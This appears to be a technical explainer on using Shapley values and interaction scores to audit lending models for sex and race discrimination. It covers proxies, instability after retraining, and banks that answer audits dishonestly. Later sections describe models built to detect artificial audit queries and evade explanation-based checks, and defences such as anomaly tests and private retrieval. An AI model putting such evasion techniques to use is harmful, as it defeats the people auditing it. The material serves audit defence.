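The proof contains a more useful bound. It first shows that the squared distance is at most d² times the average squared Shapley value, then replaces the squares with absolute values, which are at least as large for numbers between −1 and 1. An auditor can skip the replacement and average the squares, which shows that the root-mean-square gap between f and g is at most d times the root mean square of the Shapley values.

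| Features | Average absolute score at which the bound starts to help | Average absolute score needed for a 5-point gap | Root mean square score needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 points | 0.0025 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 0.0625 points | 0.000625 points | 0.25 points |

For a yes-or-no attribute, the auditor can restate this in terms of flip pairs. If half the records are for women, the best g gives each pair the midpoint of its two outputs, so the two outputs differ by twice the gap between f and g. A 5-point gap allows a typical difference of 10 points. With the same gap, if the model's outputs are only "approve" or "refuse", at most 1% of flip pairs drawn from the extended distribution can be responsive.

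The guarantee is an average, so effects on a few people could still be large. A typical gap of 5 points could be a 100-point gap for one input in 400 and no gap for the rest. If the features are strongly related, real applicants may also make up a small part of the extended distribution, and the effects could fall mostly on them. The exact theorem avoids this weakness because it covers every combination.

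These bounds assume exact Shapley values. For KernelSHAP estimates, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a version with d²(ε + η) on the right-hand side, where ε is the average absolute KernelSHAP score on the shuffled data and η is the difference between that average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. This result holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values poorly. But the paper gives no formula for η in terms of the sample size. It relies on earlier work that found the error to be small, so an auditor who wants a numerical guarantee has to bound η separately.

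### Do the guarantees extend to interaction scores?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their results only for Shapley values and KernelSHAP. Interaction scores alone could not support a similar guarantee. For example, a model that gives every woman 50% and every man 10% has no interactions, so its interaction scores are zero for everyone.

The exact theorem extends to second-order explanations if the auditor also has the single-feature scores. When an index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, adding half of each pair's score to each of its two features gives single-feature totals that satisfy the same four axioms. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, so these totals are the Shapley values. For n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the Shapley value of sex is therefore its own score plus half the sum of its pair scores. The Shapley-Taylor row in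 the cancellation example confirms this: 10 + ½(−10 − 10) = 0.

If sex and all its pairs score zero for every combination in the extended distribution, the Shapley value of sex is also zero for every combination, and the exact theorem applies. For the Shapley interaction index, the single-feature scores are already Shapley values.

Small scores also give a guarantee. The absolute Shapley value of sex can't exceed the absolute score for sex plus half the absolute scores of its pairs, so the auditor can average that sum over the extended distribution and use the average as ε. This bound is never tighter than the one from the Shapley values alone, and is often looser. Pair scores can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up in the Shapley value, but they don't strengthen the guarantee when every score is small.

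## Proxy variables that split or hide the credit of a protected attribute

A model that never uses the sex field can still treat women differently, because it may get the same information from a proxy, which can be a single permitted feature or a combination of several. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes deleting the protected attribute as a naive way to seek equal treatment, since its proxies stay in the data. When the model does use the sex field, proxies can take some or all of the credit that the field would otherwise get.

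### Five models that treat every real applicant alike

Suppose an application form has a sex field, A, and a title field, Z, whose only values are "Mr" and "Ms". Women and "Ms" are coded as 1, men and "Mr" as 0, and the two fields match on every real application. The five models in the table return a risk score from 0 to 1, and each gives 1 to every real woman and 0 to every real man. The auditor explains a woman's score using a man's record as the single baseline.

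| Model | Output for a woman titled "Mr" | Output for a man titled "Ms" | Pure effect of A | Pure effect of Z | Pure effect of the pair | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (A + Z)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| A · Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| max(A, Z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

The scores differ only because the models treat two kinds of imaginary people differently. Four of the models use the sex field, and their scores prove it. The model Z ignores the field, so its score of zero for sex is also correct. But an auditor who relied only on that zero would clear a model with the largest possible gap between women and men.

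Interaction scores distinguish three models that have the same Shapley values. A pair effect of 0 means the model averages the two fields, +1 means it requires both, and −1 means either is enough. Every woman here has the title "Ms", so there is no subgroup to penalize, but an auditor could easily misread the +1 as a special penalty for one, like the penalty for married women in the earlier examples.

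Conditional scores are the same for all five models, so they cannot show which one the bank uses. If half the applicants are women, the average output is ½, and knowing either field or both raises it to 1. The effects are therefore ½ for A, ½ for Z and −½ for the pair.

### How copies dilute an interaction

Suppose the bank's model adds 40 points to the estimate for married women, and the baseline is a single man. If the model reads sex from one field, the interaction between that field and marital status is 40 points. If it averages k fields that all record sex, each field's interaction with marital status is 40/k points, or 20 with two fields, 8 with five and 2 with twenty. The choice of interaction index makes no difference, because the model has no interactions among three or more features.

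Every real applicant gets the same estimate as before. But with twenty fields, an auditor who reports only interactions above 5 points would find none. The smaller scores are also harder to measure. Under the Hoeffding formula, distinguishing a score of 2 from zero takes 400 times as many samples as distinguishing a score of 40.

Dilution doesn't remove the proof of dependence as long as the sex field is one of the twenty, because changing that field alone still moves a married woman's estimate by 2 points. But the auditor no longer has a fair idea of how large the penalty is. Real fields are rarely exact copies, though first names, occupations and shopping habits can each carry part of the same information and share the credit in a similar way.

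Under the conditional rule, a copy dilutes the score even if the model doesn't use it. Go back to the model that gives married women 50% and everyone else 10%, with one background record for each combination of sex and marital status. For a married woman, sex and marital status each had a Shapley value of 15 points. If the auditor adds the title field to the explanation and leaves the model alone, the values become:

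| Features in the explanation | Sex | Title | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 15 | – | 15 |
| Sex, title and marital status | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

Adding the copy cuts the score for sex by more than half. The combined score for sex and title is also lower than the original 15, because some of the credit has moved to marital status. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this effect in general in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that two fairness audits of the same function would produce different numbers if only one counted the copy as a separate feature. The written plan should therefore list the features in the explanation as well as the replacement rule.

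### A proxy that no single field reveals

A combination of fields can identify sex even when no single field is related to it. For example, a town might have two districts and two employers, with the four groups below equal in size.

| | Works at the hospital | Works at the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | Women | Men |
| Lives in the south | Men | Women |

Suppose a person's district and employer together determine their sex exactly, but half the people in each district and half the people at each employer are women. This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR). An auditor who checked the two fields one at a time would find no link with sex.

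Now the bank's model has no sex field. It gives 50% to people who live in the north and work at the hospital, or live in the south and work at the mill. Everyone else gets 10%. Under the marginal rule, the average is 30% and stays there when the auditor fixes only the district or only the employer. Fixing both raises it to 50% for a woman. Each field's pure effect is therefore zero, and the pair's effect is +20 points for a woman and −20 for a man.

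Interaction scores identify the pair of fields that matters, but the auditor can learn that the pair is a proxy for sex only from records that include sex. A developer could also encode sex in three fields instead of two, in such a way that even a check of every pair would find nothing.

If the auditor adds sex to the explanation as a third feature, the conditional rule shows the connection to sex directly. Of the 20 points between a woman's estimate and the average, sex gets a Shapley value of 13.3, and district and employer get 3.3 each. Sex gets the largest share even though it is not an input to the model.

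### Credit for an attribute that the model ignores

The same habit can mislead an auditor. Suppose the protected attribute is age and the model uses only the length of the applicant's credit history, with a coefficient of 1. The two features have a correlation of 0.8, and both have a variance of 1. The applicant is one unit above the average on each. Fumagalli and colleagues give formulas for the effects in a linear model of this kind when the features follow a normal distribution:

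| Rule | Age | Credit history | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

Knowing that the applicant is one unit older than average raises the expected length of her credit history by 0.8, and so raises the expected output by 0.8. Once the auditor knows her credit history, her age adds nothing to the expected output, so the interaction term of −0.8 cancels the 0.8 that age added on its own. The model ignores age and contains no interactions, so an auditor who took these numbers as a description of the model would wrongly report that it uses age and that age and credit history can substitute for each other.

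Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect, a dispute Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate. On one side, Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also favors the marginal rule for auditors who want to evaluate the patterns a model has learned.

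Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, accept that giving credit to a variable the model doesn't use is "controversial" but consider it "essential" for fairness. They are concerned about redlining, which means using neighborhood or another associated variable to discriminate by race. A marginal score for race is zero whenever the model has no race field, no matter how well its other fields predict race.

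Mase and colleagues demonstrate their version of the conditional rule on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Race was not one of its inputs. For each coalition, they averaged the predictions for real defendants who matched the person on the coalition's features, so they needed only a list of past predictions, not access to the tool. They coded a prediction of reoffending as 1 and any other prediction as 0. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, race raised the predicted risk for every Black defendant, by an average of 0.067, and lowered it for every White defendant, by an average of 0.101.

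This is good evidence that race is associated with the predictions, even after sharing credit with the other recorded features. It is weaker evidence of redlining, because although the data included age, gender, prior crimes and the severity of the charge, race could also receive credit for anything else COMPAS used that correlates with race. Similarly, in the credit history example, the score for age would be 0.8 whether the bank chose credit history as a stand-in for age or because it predicts default. Ferrara makes a similar point about measures of group outcomes, which can flag a model for using education just because education correlates with gender.

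*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both rules, the marginal one as a description of the model and the conditional one as a way to reveal hidden dependencies. An auditor can use both, but conditional scores can miss these dependencies, depending on how they are computed. Kumar and colleagues note that TreeSHAP, a popular method for tree-based models, estimates conditional averages from the trees, which contain no information about variables outside the model. A developer could therefore supply "conditional" scores from TreeSHAP that give no credit to an attribute the model leaves out.

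### A proxy with zero scores under both rules

Even when calculated correctly, both kinds of score can be zero while outcomes depend on the protected attribute. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct an example in which the protected attribute is the square of a permitted feature. The permitted feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, so the attribute is either 4 or 1. In an illustrative model, the estimate is 30% plus 10 percentage points times the permitted feature.

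| Protected attribute | Estimates, equally common (%) | Average (%) | Share refused if the cutoff is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 and 50 | 30 | Half |
| 1 | 20 and 40 | 30 | None |

The bank refuses half of one group and nobody from the other, but the attribute's marginal score is zero because the model doesn't use it. The conditional score is also zero, because both groups have the same average and the attribute adds nothing once the auditor knows the permitted feature. For the same reasons, the attribute's interaction with that feature is zero under both rules.

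The scores don't reveal this because the value function averages the model's outputs, and the two groups differ only in the spread of their outputs. In this example, the auditor could find the problem by explaining the decision instead of the estimate. The refusal rate is 25% overall and 50% for people whose attribute is 4, so the attribute's conditional pure effect for them is +25 points.

Mougan and colleagues prove that if a model is linear and all its features, including the protected attribute, are independent, then the attribute's Shapley values are zero for everyone exactly when demographic parity holds. Independence rules out proxies, so the result does not apply to the cases that worry auditors most. For those cases, Mougan and colleagues propose testing whether the protected attribute can be predicted from the other features' Shapley values.

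### When retraining changes which feature gets the credit

The five models at the start of this section fit the bank's data equally well, so the data can't determine which one the bank ends up with. Sometimes chance does. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of features by their average absolute Shapley values. They prove that when features are correlated and different training runs can favor different ones, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

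- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the scores of the model it describes.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on zip code, and another produces a model that relies more on income. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one model's scores. The researchers also checked this argument by computer.

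Their fairness-audit theorem applies this to an audit that flags a proxy, such as zip code, if it outranks a neutral feature, such as income. If the two features are strongly correlated and have similar importance on average over many training runs, an audit of a single model flags the proxy with probability one-half, apart from an error term. Two audits of separately trained models then reach opposite conclusions half the time.

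A newly trained model has a roughly even chance of reversing the order of two features only if their average importance is very close. The figure of one-half comes from an earlier theorem that assumes training treats the two features symmetrically. When one feature is more important on average, Caraker and colleagues estimate the chance of a reversal as Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the average gap in importance, σ is how much the gap varies between training runs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 16% if Δ equals σ and about 2% if Δ is twice σ.

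More importantly, the coin flip happens when the model is retrained. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model, with the same settings and exact calculations, will get the same ranking however correlated its features are. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their experiments illustrates it. When they turned off random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular tree-model program, all 50 models ranked the features identically, whatever their random seed. Their statement that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" is therefore too broad for an audit of one fixed model. The theorem is a reason not to assume that an audit's finding will still hold after the bank retrains the model.

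It also concerns only which of two features matters more, so an auditor can still prove that the model uses zip code by finding two applications that differ only in zip code and get different outputs.

The measured flip rates show how often retrained models disagreed about the order of two features:

| Data and models | Features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records, 50 models | Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
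| Breast cancer records, 50 models | Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Synthetic credit data, 25 models | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Synthetic credit data, 25 models | Credit score and years employed | 0.92 | 12% |
| Synthetic credit data, 25 models | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

The breast cancer figures may be somewhat high, since each of those models had its own split of training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test data fixed, the share of unstable pairs in that dataset fell from 37% to 23%. Correlation alone is a poor guide to which pairs are unstable. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, a US lender, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important as length of credit history, so retraining did not change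 their order.

Applicants can be affected more when many features are correlated. In a simulated lending system with five income-related features correlated at 0.7, 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of 25 retrained models.

The paper gives two incompatible thresholds for how far apart two features' true coefficients must be for the features' order to be safe at a correlation of 0.9. One set of results, which varies both the correlation and the difference between the coefficients, shows a flip rate of 40% at a difference of 0.5 and 19% at 0.7, and puts the threshold at a difference of about 0.9. A finer set, with 20 XGBoost models at each setting and coefficients that average 1, shows a flip rate of 48% at a difference of 0.1 and no flips from 0.2 upward. An auditor shouldn't apply either threshold to a real bank's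 model without testing it on that model.

Switching to conditional scores does not solve the problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same impossibility applies if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure.

Some learning methods also split credit more evenly than others. In the paper's analysis, a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest, like models A and Z. A random forest trains its trees separately and spreads the credit almost evenly, which is closer to (A + Z)/2. For gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the ones before it, the theory predicts that the favored feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the others, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, that is a factor of 5.3. The measured factor, based on how often the trees used each feature,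 was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

### Scoring the proxies as a group

When several fields share one piece of information, an auditor can address the problem by replacing them all at once. Fumagalli and colleagues call the change in v when a whole set of features enters the coalition together a joint effect. For all five models of sex and title, the joint effect of the two fields is 1. In the dilution example, treating the k copies as one feature restores its interaction with marital status to 40 points. The hybrids are also more realistic, since none has a woman titled "Mr".

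Caraker and colleagues recommend similar reporting for groups of correlated features. The auditor gives the group's total and warns that the order of the features within it may change after retraining.

A group score cannot show which member of the group the model used. It is 1 even for the model Z, which ignores sex, so it shows only that the model uses at least one of the fields. This tells the auditor less as the group grows. A group that included income would get credit for every legitimate use of income, and a group of all the features would always score the whole difference between the prediction and the average. The auditor should report the group's score, which concerns use of the information, alongside the score for sex alone, which concerns use of that field.

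Another approach divides up the gap between women and men instead of one person's prediction. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the Shapley value both to define unfairness under standard group criteria and to explain where it comes from. In census data on income, it attributes the unfairness between genders to age, hours worked and marital status. This gives the auditor a list of possible proxies, along with statistical tests.

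An auditor who already has Shapley values can do a simpler version by averaging each feature's Shapley value over women and subtracting its average over men. These differences add up to the gap in average output between the two groups. But exact copies cause the same problem as before. With a man as the baseline, the gap between women and men is 1 for all five models, but the part attributed to the sex field is 1, 0, ½, ½ and ½.

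### Shapley-Owen effects

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* proposes setting limits on how much sensitive sets of inputs, such as gender and ethnicity together, may matter to a model's decisions. It measures the importance of a set S over the whole population as

val(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

Let val(S) be the variance in the model's output that someone could predict from the features in S alone. The Shapley-Owen effect of a set is its Shapley interaction index, computed with val in place of v. For a model with two inputs, i and j, the effect of the pair is val(ij) − val(i) − val(j).

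For the two earlier examples, the table gives each quantity as a share of the total variance, with equal numbers of women and men.

| Features | First field alone | Second field alone | Both fields | Shapley-Owen effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and title, any of the five models | 100% | 100% | 100% | −100% |
| District and employer | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100% |

The measure correctly gives the pair all the credit for the hidden combination. It also gives the same result for all five models of sex and title, so it doesn't depend on their outputs for imaginary people. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model uses sex.

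The negative effect can mislead anyone writing a fairness limit. A rule that "the effect of sex and title together must stay below 5%" would pass all five models, each of which scores −100%, even though the two fields explain everything the models do. The value is negative because the Shapley-Owen effect of a pair measures interaction, and the two fields are redundant. A limit on the pair's total importance should use val(S), which is 100%.

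The calculation also requires a lot of computation, since each set of features needs its own conditional averages. The paper reduces this work by approximating the model with a polynomial. Part of the calculation is then the same for every model and only has to be done once, and the auditor can reuse the polynomial for other sets of features until the model or the population changes. Repeated audits therefore take less computation, but the auditor still has to fit the polynomial accurately from queries.

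### Predicting the protected attribute from the inputs

Both kinds of group measure require the auditor to know which fields belong together. One way to find out is to try to predict sex from the other inputs without using the bank's model, on records that include sex. Raskutti and colleagues fit this into their framework by treating proxy detection as a conditional test in which the protected attribute replaces the outcome.

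To test whether other fields reveal sex, an auditor needs a predictor that can combine them. In the town with two districts and two employers, a model that only adds up separate contributions from each field would guess sex correctly half the time, while a table of the four combinations would identify it every time. Failure to predict sex is therefore weak evidence that the fields don't reveal it if the auditor has tried only predictors that can't combine fields.

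Copies also cause a problem for conditional tests. Under Raskutti and colleagues' definition, a field is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information beyond the other fields. If the form has both a title and a second field that records sex, each adds nothing to the other, so both count as irrelevant even though either one reveals sex completely. The auditor should first measure how well all the fields together predict sex, then remove groups of fields and see when the accuracy falls.

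Successfully predicting a protected attribute from the model's inputs shows only that the inputs contain information about it. A bank's records often allow a fairly good guess at an applicant's sex, but the model may not use the fields that make the guess possible. The prediction step is most useful for choosing a group of fields, which the auditor can then replace together in queries to the model. To find out whether the outputs differ between women and men, the auditor needs a group outcome test.

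### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH for unstable rankings. The developer trains the model many times with different random seeds, and the auditor averages each feature's absolute Shapley values over all the versions. Two equally important features then get nearly equal averages, which reflects their importance better than an order that depends on the seed.

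If two features differ in importance, keeping the chance of ranking them in the wrong order at 5% requires averaging about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the gap in importance and σ is the gap's variation between runs. That is 11 models when Δ is 0.5σ and about 120 when Δ is 0.15σ. On synthetic data with ten features and a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. The hardest pair in the breast cancer data still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so there may have been no second set to compare with the first.

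To do this, an outside auditor needs the bank to retrain the model or share its data and training code. The auditor also has to trust that the retrained models come from the same process as the deployed one. The average describes that process rather than any particular model. If half the training runs produced model A and half produced model Z, sex would get an average score of ½, but a bank that deployed Z would be using a model that ignores the sex field.

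Interaction scores can differ in sign between runs, so they can cancel when averaged. If half the runs produced A · Z and half produced max(A, Z), the pair's effects of +1 and −1 would average to zero, although the two fields interact in every version. Averaging absolute values, as DASH does for single features, would give 1.

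## When the developer may answer the audit dishonestly

So far we have assumed that the bank answers every query truthfully. If the bank might answer dishonestly, the auditor has to separate what it controls from what it takes on trust.

Drawing its own background data protects the auditor from a skewed sample, and computing the scores itself protects it from false ones. But neither precaution shows that the model's outputs are genuine. Three risks remain:

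- The answers may come from a model other than the one customers face.
- The model may treat unusual queries differently from ordinary applications.
- The bank may change the model once the audit is over.

The second risk matters most for interaction scores. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) recounts how researchers have shown that software can recognize hybrid inputs and that explanation scores can mislead auditors as a result. Column shuffling has the same weakness because it also produces unrealistic inputs.

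Dishonest answers mainly make favorable findings less reliable. A bank that wants to pass has no reason to invent a dependence on sex, so a responsive flip pair is still strong evidence against the bank, but a score of zero may show only how the bank chose to answer.

### Explanations with no single right answer

A bank can also mislead without giving a false answer. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. In adversarial settings, the bank gains from an explanation that nobody can challenge.

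They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so every explanation depends on the choice of explanation method, settings and background data. The scores also depend on the exact shape of the model, including in regions with no real applicants. Many combinations of these choices are defensible, so the bank can use one that suits it, and a court has no correct explanation to compare it with.

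Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with several small experiments. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person, and each method gave a different account of which features mattered most. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast cancer records, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

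An auditor who writes down the method and background data before the first query takes most of these choices away from the bank, but the bank still chooses the shape of the model. That choice can greatly affect the explanation. The five models of sex and title gave identical results for each real applicant, yet the sex field's share of the credit ranged from none to all.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. Access to the source code would not make the explanations reliable, because the examiner would still have no standard for which one is correct. This argument is convincing against scores that the bank supplies. It is weaker against scores that the auditor computes, because Bordt and colleagues accept that a direct test may resemble an explanation method, as long as the examiner designs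 and runs it.

### Can customers check the explanations they receive?

Some outside groups cannot query the model. A consumer organization, for instance, might have only the decisions and explanations the bank gave its members. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many decisions and explanations it would need in order to check whether the explanations match the model.

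A local explanation here consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule for that region, for example "the bank refuses people with incomes between $30,000 and $35,000 and less than two years in their job". The explanation fails if the rule disagrees with the model for at least a share γ of the people in the region. The goal of the audit is to estimate how often explanations fail.

To test a rule, the group needs records of other people in the same region. The crucial quantity is therefore the locality, λ, which is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any checking method there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. With

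n ≤ c₀/(ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

records, the method's estimate is outside the permitted error at least a third of the time. Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

They also give a method that works with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records, ignoring constants and logarithms. In this formula, ε₁ is the slack allowed in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the slack in the estimated share of failures. If every region covers at least 1% of the population, γ is 20% and ε₁ is 10%, the second term is 250,000. With regions that cover one person in a million, it is 2.5 billion.

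Regions can easily be that small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either gives the wrong answer on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one record in 19,683 with ten features and one in 1.16 billion with 20, so with 20 features no bank has enough customers for the check.

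These bounds do not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a local rule, but the consumer organization is hardly better off for that. Its members can check that their scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the background average, but infinitely many sets of scores have the same total. In the four-record example, 15 for each feature would pass this check, and so would 0 for sex and 30 for marital status. Only someone who can query hybrids can tell which pair is right.

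### How far a model can move after the audit

Even truthful answers bind the bank only on the inputs the auditor tried. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, work out how much freedom that leaves the bank. In their setting, the auditor checks up to B records from a known dataset. The bank may then deploy any model that gives the same answers on those records.

Suppose the dataset has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the certified model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The bank could widen this 10-point gap by approving any of the 2,000 men it now refuses, or by refusing any of the 2,500 women it now approves. That makes N = 4,500 decisions that could change for the worse. Verma and colleagues prove that the gap can grow by at least

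(N − B)/s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. If the auditor checks 500 records, the result is (4,500 − 500)/5,000 = 0.8, so the gap could rise from 10 points to 90.

This is the best case for the auditor, because it assumes that all 500 checks fell on the 4,500 decisions that matter. A random sample of 500 would include about 225 of those decisions and leave room for growth of 85.5 points. To hold the growth to 10 points, the auditor would have to check 4,000 well-chosen records out of 10,000.

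An auditor may also want its sample to be informative. If the sample must contain equal numbers of men and women, and its gap must be within five points of the certified model's gap, the possible growth with 500 checks is about 84 points. The auditor must use some of its checks on decisions that could not have widened the gap.

The bounds assume a model that can memorize any set of answers. Verma and colleagues measured much smaller changes when they limited the bank to logistic regression or a small neural network. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could change very little after about 50 checks. But an outside auditor can't rely on that limit, because the deployed system may include hand-written rules as well as the model.

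Computing interaction scores takes many queries but fixes the model's answers for few real people. The full calculation for ten features and 100 background records took around 100,000 queries. Those queries fix the answers for only the applicant and the 100 people in the background data, plus anyone else who happens to match a hybrid.

All of this can happen without the bank intending it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. An audit finding therefore needs a date, and the auditor needs to return with new records. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits and monitoring after deployment to future work, so their formulas can't be used to calculate how often the auditor should return.

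### Anomaly checks on the answers

Carmichael and Scheirer propose a test for whether a model treats hybrids differently from real records. It requires only yes-or-no outputs and a set of realistic records that the auditor has collected itself:

1. Query the model on the real records.
2. For each record in a held-out part of that set, find the 15 nearest of the other records and compare the answers. The score is 1 if all the neighbors got the same answer as the record and 0 if none did. Mixed cases fall in between, depending on distance.
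3. Score the hybrids in the same way, against the same real neighbors.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. A large positive difference means that the model's answers to hybrids are more out of line than its answers to real people.

They tried this on three datasets, with both honest and dishonest models. The table shows the difference from step 4. Where a cell has two values, they come from two versions of the dishonest model. LIME, the other method they tested, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for artificial inputs close to the applicant's.

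| Data | SHAP, honest | SHAP, dishonest | LIME, honest | LIME, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German credit records | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| US communities and crime | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any cutoff between about 0 and 0.12 separates every honest model from every dishonest one. For LIME, the cutoff has to be between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the results, and their models were simple rules based on one or two features, so the perfect separation is little evidence of what the error rate would be on a bank's model. They expect a developer who answers dishonestly only occasionally to be harder to catch, but they did not test this.

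A model can fail the test even when its developer is honest. Its training data contained few inputs like the hybrids, and that alone may make its outputs on them erratic. A high score is a reason to run more queries, but an auditor shouldn't report it as proof of bad faith.

The auditor can use the same tool to filter the queries, dropping hybrids whose answers look anomalous and drawing new ones until it has enough. In the SHAP tests, the filtered scores for dishonest models were close to the scores for honest ones, with an average squared difference of at most 0.02. On COMPAS, race reappeared among the most important features. In one LIME test on the crime data, the racial makeup of the community rose only to second place in importance.

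Filtering can remove the evidence the auditor is looking for, because a genuine rule that affects very few people, such as a penalty for young married women, may also look like an anomaly among its neighbors. The filter may drop only one member of a flip pair, and a non-zero score would then no longer prove dependence. The auditor should keep the unfiltered log and search it for responsive pairs.

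Another defense is to make the replacement values more realistic in the first place. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, software distinguished LIME's artificial inputs from real records with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of input. For SHAP, which borrows its replacement values from background data, the figure was 71% to 85%, and guessing would give 50%. They also review three methods that go further:

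- Neighborhood SHAP takes its background data from people similar to the applicant.
- EMaP changes inputs only in ways that preserve the overall shape of the data.
- CLIME, a version of LIME, accepts only inputs that satisfy constraints written by experts, and it requires discrete data.

All three reduce the problem, according to the review, though it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the usual properties of Shapley values. If an auditor simply picks background records that resemble the applicant, a non-zero score is still proof, but most of those records may be women's, and these add nothing to her score for sex.

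### Hiding which records count

If the bank knows which records an auditor will use to compare men and women, a few changed answers can decide the result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 200 men and 200 women, two changed answers can hide one percentage point of the gap. In general, the minimum is

(d − ε) × n_min

where d is the true gap in approval rates, ε is the largest gap the audit permits, and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

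Their protocol keeps the bank from learning which records are in the sample. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large candidate set of records.
2. The bank runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, which fixes the contents of the table without revealing them.
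3. The auditor draws a random sample from the candidate set. It adds a few check records whose answers it already knows, for example from the bank's public website.
4. For each record, the auditor sends an encrypted request. The bank's server combines the request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read.
5. The auditor verifies that the results came from the table in step 2. It then calculates the gap and compares the check records with their known answers.

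The bank sees the candidate set but not which entries the auditor read. The auditor learns only the answers it requested, which protects the bank's model from copying.

Since the bank does not know the sample, it can pass reliably only by lowering the gap across the whole candidate set, and by more than the audit requires, because a random sample may look worse than the set it came from. Godinot and colleagues prove that a bank passes with probability at least 1 − δ if the gap in its answers on the candidate set is no more than

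ε − √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)

To get there, it is enough to change

[d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)] × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set.

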